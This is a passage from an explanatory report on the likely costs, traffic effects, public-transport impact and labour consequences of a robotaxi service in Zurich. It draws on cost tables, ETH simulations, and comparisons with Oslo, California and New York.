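| Vehicle | $75,000, lasting 300,000 km | 54 | 0.39 |
| Electricity, tyres and maintenance | 8 centimes per km driven | 22 | 0.16 |
| Cleaning | Once a day, at 15 francs | 15 | 0.11 |
| Depot and administration | Parking, fleet management and overheads | 34 | 0.24 |
| Remote operators | Three on duty for 100 cars, at 57 francs an hour | 41 | 0.29 |
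| Total | | 166 | 1.19 |

The total leaves out insurance, mapping, software development, profit and value added tax, so a real fare would have to be higher. Driving without a rider nearly doubles the cost of each kilometre with one. If the car had a rider aboard for all 270 kilometres, each kilometre would cost 61 centimes.

The number of cars per operator matters even more. With one operator for every four cars, the limit in the Furttal trial, operators would cost 342 francs per car per day and the total would rise to 3.34 francs per kilometre. The Chinese company Pony.ai had reached 20 cars per operator by early 2025, according to Human Progress. At that ratio, the total would be about 1.38 francs. The choice of vehicle matters less. Using the $175,000 Jaguar would bring the total to 1.70 francs.

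Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, has published a fuller budget. *The economics of a shared autonomous on-demand service* (2025) estimates that 500 shared driverless cars would cost €560 million over ten years, including preparation, depots, a control centre and central staff. This comes to €0.92 per passenger-kilometre, which seems cheaper than the Zurich estimate. But Ruter assumes that each car carries an average of 1.9 passengers over about 265 kilometres a day, nearly twice the distance that Waymo's Californian cars drive with riders.

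Ruter's budget comes to about €460 per car per day in service. If each car drove only 140 kilometres a day with riders, that would be about €3.30 per kilometre, although some costs would fall if the cars drove less. A cost of 1.20 to just over 3 francs per kilometre therefore seems realistic for an early Zurich service. Large fleets should cost less per kilometre, and Ruter expects the ten-year average to fall to €0.51 per passenger-kilometre with 3,000 cars.

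For a ten-kilometre trip, the comparison looks like this:

| Way of travelling | Francs for one person |
|---|---|
| Public transport with a season ticket | Nothing extra |
| Public transport with a half-fare card | 3 |
| Public transport at full price | 6 |
| Robotaxi at cost, newer van | 12 |
| Robotaxi at cost, Jaguar | 17 |
| Uber | About 23 |
| Robotaxi at cost, newer van with one operator for four cars | 33 |
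| Taxi | About 44 |

The public transport prices assume a fare of 60 centimes per kilometre with a minimum of 2.70 francs, as *Simulation of Policies for Automated Ride-Hailing and Ride-Pooling Services* (Kagho, Balac and colleagues, 2024) does for Zurich. Tickets are actually priced by zone, so the price of a particular trip may differ. The Uber figure is the least certain because the app's prices change with demand. It assumes that a ride costs a little over half as much as a taxi, as Ruter reports for Oslo.

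For someone travelling alone, public transport is clearly cheapest. If fares only covered costs, four people sharing the newer van would each pay 3 francs, half the price of a full-fare ticket. Robotaxis might therefore attract families and groups of friends before they attract commuters, who mostly travel alone and often already have a season ticket.

Robotaxi fares may fall less than costs. PwC's *The Evolution of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the University of St. Gallen, forecasts that a German robotaxi will cost €0.76 to €0.87 per kilometre in 2035, compared with €1.49 to €2.49 for a taxi with a driver. But it forecasts a fare of about €1.87 per kilometre. A robotaxi company can keep much of the saving if its only competitors are taxis.

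Current American costs are much higher than any of these estimates. The University of St. Gallen's *Robotaxis* (2026) puts them at $5 to $10 per kilometre, more than an ordinary taxi, and cites forecasts of $0.40 to $1.10 for Europe and the United States by 2035. Development and expansion probably account for part of the gap, and a large fleet can spread those costs over many more rides. Still, Waymo might reach a price of 12 francs for ten kilometres eventually, but probably not at launch.

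### Zurich in the computer

ETH researchers have simulated automated taxis in Zurich for about a decade. They use MATSim, a program in which thousands of virtual residents each have a daily plan, such as going to work, shopping and returning home. The residents choose between walking, cycling, driving, public transport and a robotaxi, depending on price and time. If many choose a robotaxi, waiting times rise and some switch to another option. The researchers repeat the simulated day until prices, waiting times and demand stabilise.

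The earliest studies were simpler. Boesch, Ciari and Axhausen (2016) fixed the demand and looked at how many shared cars could serve it. Such a model can show that a shared fleet needs fewer cars than private ownership does, but not how many people would leave the tram. *Fleet operational policies for automated mobility* (2019) tested different ways of assigning cars to customers and moving empty cars to where demand was likely. The choice of method strongly affected waiting times and costs, so two companies with equally large fleets could offer different services.

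Later studies let people choose how to travel. EE World's *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities* describes an ETH simulation in which 3,000 taxis were the best fleet size. Sebastian Hörl and colleagues then combined Becker's cost estimates with a survey of residents in *Simulation of price, customer behaviour and system impact* (2021). Demand peaked at about 150,000 rides a day with 4,000 cars, an average wait of four minutes and a price of 0.75 francs per kilometre. Demand was lower with fewer cars because people waited longer, and with more cars because each ride had to cost more.

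In the simulation by Hörl and colleagues, the distance driven rose by up to 100%, and they judged the overall effect on the transport system to be largely negative. Each simulated car carried only one passenger at a time, and the authorities did nothing to limit the service. The result is a reason for concern about an unregulated market, but it can't be used to predict what Zurich would allow, particularly since a canton can refuse an operating area because of unwanted extra traffic.

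It is also implausible that 4,000 cars would double all traffic in the city. At Waymo's 270 kilometres per car per day, they would drive about 1.1 million kilometres a day. Zurich's residents would drive over nine million if they matched the Swiss average. Even if residents drove only half that much, the robotaxis would add less than a quarter to that distance. The 100% figure probably refers to a narrower set of trips, such as those within the service area, and leaves out much of the traffic coming in from outside.

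A first fleet of a hundred cars would drive 27,000 kilometres a day, about 0.3% of the nine million. That is too little to notice in the city's traffic statistics, though people might notice the cars outside the main station on a Saturday night.

### Why fewer private cars can mean more driving

The most useful recent simulation is by Kagho and colleagues, who had funding from FEDRO and used a survey from 2022 and 2023. It covers the city and a five-kilometre belt around it. In the simulation, people can book a robotaxi for themselves or share one with strangers. Each trip has a base fare of 2.50 francs, plus 26 centimes per kilometre for a private ride or 50 for a shared one. The private ride is cheaper per kilometre because the researchers expect a commercial company to set low fares to attract customers, while the shared service would be part of public transport.

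Private cars' share of trips fell from 36.4% to 26.7%, and public transport's fell from 27% to 22.3%, so robotaxis took more trips from cars than from public transport. Yet the total distance vehicles drove rose by about a third.

Suppose ten people each take a robotaxi for five kilometres. Five would otherwise have driven, and five would have used public transport, walked or cycled. The robotaxis therefore replace 25 kilometres of private driving. If they run empty for a quarter of their distance, as in the simulation, they drive 67 kilometres in total, and traffic grows by 42 kilometres. If they run empty for 47.9% of their distance, as recorded in California, they drive 96 kilometres, and traffic grows by 71.

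Sharing rides could in principle offset this. Ruter calculates that 10,000 shared cars around Oslo could cut driving by 514 million kilometres a year, assuming that each car carries an average of 1.9 people and that the service replaces private car trips. In the Zurich simulation, shared cars carried an average of only 1.15 people when they weren't empty, because few people wanted to go the same way at the same time. The simulation's figure is more relevant to Zurich, although it leaves out families and friends who travel together.

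Kagho and colleagues also tested two policies. The first subsidised shared rides by up to 80% where public transport is poor. Shared rides more than tripled and the average number of people per car rose to 1.35, but the average wait went from three minutes to nine. The subsidy also drew people from public transport, and driving increased further. The second policy charged 6 francs for entering the city in a car or robotaxi that wasn't shared. It had little effect on people's choices because it applied only to trips into the city.

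In the researchers' results for Zurich, private robotaxi rides fell from 34,320 to 15,686 a day when shared rides became cheaper. A city that wanted people to share could therefore probably persuade many robotaxi customers to do so, as long as it could avoid emptying its buses too. The researchers conclude that private and shared robotaxis hardly compete with each other, which fits their results for Chur, a smaller and more car-dependent city, but not those for Zurich.

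Two features of the simulation make its figures uncertain. A private ten-kilometre ride costs about 5 francs in it, less than half the 12 francs estimated above, and fewer people would use the service at a higher price. The Zurich results also represent only a tenth of the population, served by 2,600 cars. Serving everyone in the same way might need up to 26,000, though a larger fleet should be more efficient because a free car is more often near the next customer.

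Real-world data from California cast doubt on the simulated fleets' efficiency. In the 2021 study, each car served about 38 rides a day. Waymo's cars in California serve about 20, and they run empty almost twice as much as the cars in the newer study. California's cities are more spread out than Zurich, so the gap might be smaller in Zurich. But if Zurich's robotaxis performed like California's, the city would need more cars and more driving for the same number of rides than in the simulations.

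The effect on car ownership is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the work by Hörl's group, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated taxis expected to increase vehicles miles traveled* (2020), ownership fell by about five percentage points. In Becker's survey, ownership rose slightly when people could also buy an automated car. Kagho and colleagues estimate that about 20% of adults in the Zurich region would buy an automated car and 14% would give up their car. Robotaxis may help some households do without a car, but the same technology would make owning one more attractive to others.

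### Trams, buses and the last train home

In the newer simulation, public transport lost about one in six of its trips. Income would fall by less than that at first, because passengers with season tickets have already paid, but some of them might not renew. The trams would still have to run, so carrying fewer passengers would save the operator almost nothing.

Zurich's busy lines are nevertheless in a strong position. Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, concluded that public transport in its present form stays competitive only where many people travel together, as in dense cities. By Becker's figures, a Zurich bus costs about 7 francs per kilometre. A robotaxi costs 1.19 francs per kilometre, or 84 centimes per person with an average of 1.4 people aboard. The bus is therefore cheaper per person once it carries about nine people, and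 the average Zurich bus in Becker's data carries 13.

Automation would also make buses cheaper. Becker estimates that an automated electric bus costs 57% less than a conventional one, so it would need only four passengers to match the robotaxi on cost. Hochbahn, Hamburg's public transport company, expects scheduled buses to benefit most from automation. It has an interest in saying so, but PwC also expects automated buses to cost 31% to 67% less than electric buses with drivers by 2035. Comparing a future robotaxi with today's bus therefore unfairly favours the robotaxi.

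Trams already carry many more people per driver than taxis, so automating them would save less per passenger. They can also move crowds that robotaxis could not. If 200 people leaving a football match took robotaxis in pairs instead of a tram, they would need 100 cars. At six metres per car, including gaps, the queue would be 600 metres long.

A dense public transport network leaves robotaxis little to add on the main corridors. The University of St. Gallen expects only a limited extra benefit in cities that already offer many ways to travel, and Sauvain makes the same point about busy Swiss routes. But this argument is weaker away from those corridors. In Becker's data for the Zurich region, people cover 57% of their distance by car and 32% by public transport, so there must be many trips for which the tram or train isn't convenient enough, especially between suburbs.

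Late evenings are another gap. A bus with three passengers at one in the morning costs more per person than a robotaxi would, even at twice the estimate above. A city could drop the emptiest late buses and pay for robotaxi rides to the nearest station instead. It would have to keep enough cars available when a concert ends and provide another option for passengers who can't use the app or get into the car.

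Robotaxis would probably bring the largest social benefit in the countryside, where people without a car may wait an hour for a bus. But the commercial case is weakest there, because customers are few, trips are long, and the car often has to drive back empty. The University of St. Gallen describes this conflict and suggests making robotaxis part of subsidised public transport in some regions. This supports Franz Grüter's argument about unprofitable rural lines, but taxpayers would still have to pay.

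Thomsen and Liedtke (2025) simulated a shared on-demand service in the region around Schweinfurt, Germany, which has 432,000 people and poor public transport. The service took people from door to door or to the nearest railway station, and it attracted 14% of all trips. Many of its users had previously driven, but traffic could still grow in some areas because others had walked, cycled or taken the bus. The Furttal trial can't yet confirm such results, since its cars run only in the afternoon, when the need is smaller than at night.

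### A roadmap to 23,000 vehicles

The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility's roadmap sets out roughly 95 vehicles for 2030, around 3,000 passenger vehicles by 2035 and around 23,000 by 2040, according to Sauvain. These figures are development steps, not a forecast of demand.

About 80 of the 95 vehicles carry passengers, so their number would have to double every year between 2030 and 2035, then grow by about 50% a year until 2040. Waymo has expanded at such rates in the United States, but with one driving system and without having to satisfy 26 cantons.

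If the vehicles were spread evenly by population, the city of Zurich would have about 150 in 2035 and 1,150 in 2040. Companies would probably put more vehicles per resident in Zurich than in a mountain valley, so the city's actual share could be several times larger. Even so, the 4,000 cars in Hörl's simulation would be more than a sixth of the national total for 2040. If fleets grow at this pace, the large effects in the simulations would therefore come in the 2040s, which leaves the authorities time to set limits while fleets are small.

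### Drivers' work

Probably a few thousand people drive taxis and ride-hailing cars in Zurich. Nobody knows the exact number, partly because many drive part-time and some work for several services. At London's rate of about 13 licensed drivers per 1,000 inhabitants, Zurich would have 6,000, but London has unusually many minicabs.

The amount of driving a fleet would replace is easier to estimate. In Becker's data, a Zurich taxi has a passenger aboard for 46% of the driver's working time and averages 22.4 km/h, so a driver carries passengers for about 83 kilometres in an eight-hour shift. A robotaxi that carries them for 140 kilometres a day does the work of 1.7 shifts. A hundred robotaxis working every day would do the work of about 280 full-time drivers who take weekends and ordinary holidays off.

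This is an upper limit, because not every robotaxi passenger would otherwise take a taxi. If only half would, the fleet would replace the work of 140 drivers. The share could well be high at first, since robotaxi fares would be closer to Uber's than to the tram's. Later, lower fares would attract more people from public transport and private cars, so each additional robotaxi would replace fewer drivers.

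Many drivers would see their pay fall before they lost their jobs. Suppose a driver completes ten rides in a shift and earns 15 francs from each after expenses. If robotaxis take a fifth of the rides and no driver quits, the driver completes eight and earns 120 francs instead of 150, working the same hours but spending more of them waiting. A fixed wage would protect some drivers for a while, but their employers would have less reason to replace those who leave.

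There is little evidence from Waymo's American cities on whether this is happening. Ride-hailing companies rarely publish drivers' earnings by city, and earnings also fall when more people sign up to drive or when the app takes a larger share of the fare. Waymo's Californian cars carried riders for about 28 million kilometres between July and September 2026. At the Zurich rate, that would be work for about 6,000 full-time drivers, and for fewer at California's higher speeds. Some of those rides would not have taken place without Waymo, so this is not a count of lost jobs.

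Retirements could reduce the number of drivers who lose their jobs. PwC says Germany's taxi drivers are ageing and too few young people are joining the trade. It models a slow change in which robotaxis replace 80% of the country's 55,000 taxis by 2047, which could let a 60-year-old driver finish a normal career. Retirements wouldn't protect a 35-year-old Uber driver in a city where Waymo adds several hundred cars in a year, as it has done in the United States.

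A robotaxi fleet still needs remote operators, cleaners, mechanics and staff to recover stranded cars. PwC expects automated public transport to need about half an employee per vehicle in 2035, instead of one or two drivers. At that rate, 100 robotaxis would create about 50 jobs. The remote operators would have to work in Switzerland.

The number of cars each operator supervises strongly affects both the number of jobs and the cost of a ride. With one operator for every four cars, the control centre for a fleet of 100 would need about 125 employees instead of 15, but a ride would cost 3.34 francs per kilometre and fewer people would use the service. The ratio should be based on safety rather than on jobs or fares.

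Some taxi drivers could become operators, since they already have a licence and know the city. They would need training from the manufacturer, and a job at a screen wouldn't suit all of them. Cleaning jobs would be easier to get but probably pay less. The new work is also less flexible than driving for an app, which matters to drivers who study or have another job.

If robotaxis took work from Swiss drivers, the support they could claim would depend on their legal status. Unia, the country's largest union, has long argued that Uber's drivers are employees, and in 2023 the Federal Supreme Court agreed for social insurance purposes. Employees who lose work can normally claim unemployment benefits, but self-employed taxi owners can't. The owners may also have a car to pay off, so robotaxis could hurt them more.

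By early December 2026, neither Swiss unions nor taxi associations had taken a widely known position on Waymo's plans for Zurich. This may be because Waymo had not announced a service they could oppose. The left-wing parties behind the October motion in the city parliament focused mainly on traffic and safety rather than drivers' jobs.

The city government had no widely known position on Waymo either, but its transport goals suggest it would be cautious. In 2011, Zurich's voters approved an initiative to raise the share of trips made on foot, by bicycle and by public transport. Robotaxis would work against that aim if they took passengers from trams, but could support it if they brought people to suburban stations at night. The city therefore has reason to care about where and when the cars run, as well as how many there are.

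London shows how the dispute could develop as a robotaxi service nears launch. According to heise online, unions there already complain that app drivers earn far less than the minimum wage, and there is no plan to help the city's drivers into other work. Low pay complicates the politics because these jobs are hard to defend as good ones, but the people who take them often have few alternatives.

### How New York kept Waymo out

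New York is the clearest case of politics stopping Waymo. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed commercial pilots outside New York City in January 2026, but opposition led her to withdraw the plan a month later. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion from the city to its mayor, Zohran Mamdani, labour unions and an influential taxi lobby.

Popa's article mentions other opponents besides the taxi lobby, so its headline is too simple in giving the lobby as the reason. But New York's taxi owners did have an unusual amount to lose. Many had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, tradable taxi licences that once sold for more than $1 million each and collapsed in value after Uber arrived. Zurich has no comparable market in taxi licences, so its drivers have less money at stake and probably less political weight.

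The law also makes opponents' task harder in Zurich than in New York, where robotaxi companies needed politicians to change the rules and opponents only had to prevent that. Swiss federal law already allows driverless cars in approved areas, so opponents would have to persuade the canton to refuse an application or restrict the service. The canton would need grounds that the ordinance recognises. The ordinance mentions extra traffic and harm to public transport, but not protecting taxi drivers' incomes.

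A pilot would be easier to stop, because the city could refuse consent for its own streets. Zurich's voters can also launch a popular initiative to change cantonal law if they collect 6,000 signatures. The initiative couldn't override the federal rules, but it could cover matters that the canton decides, such as taxi licences.
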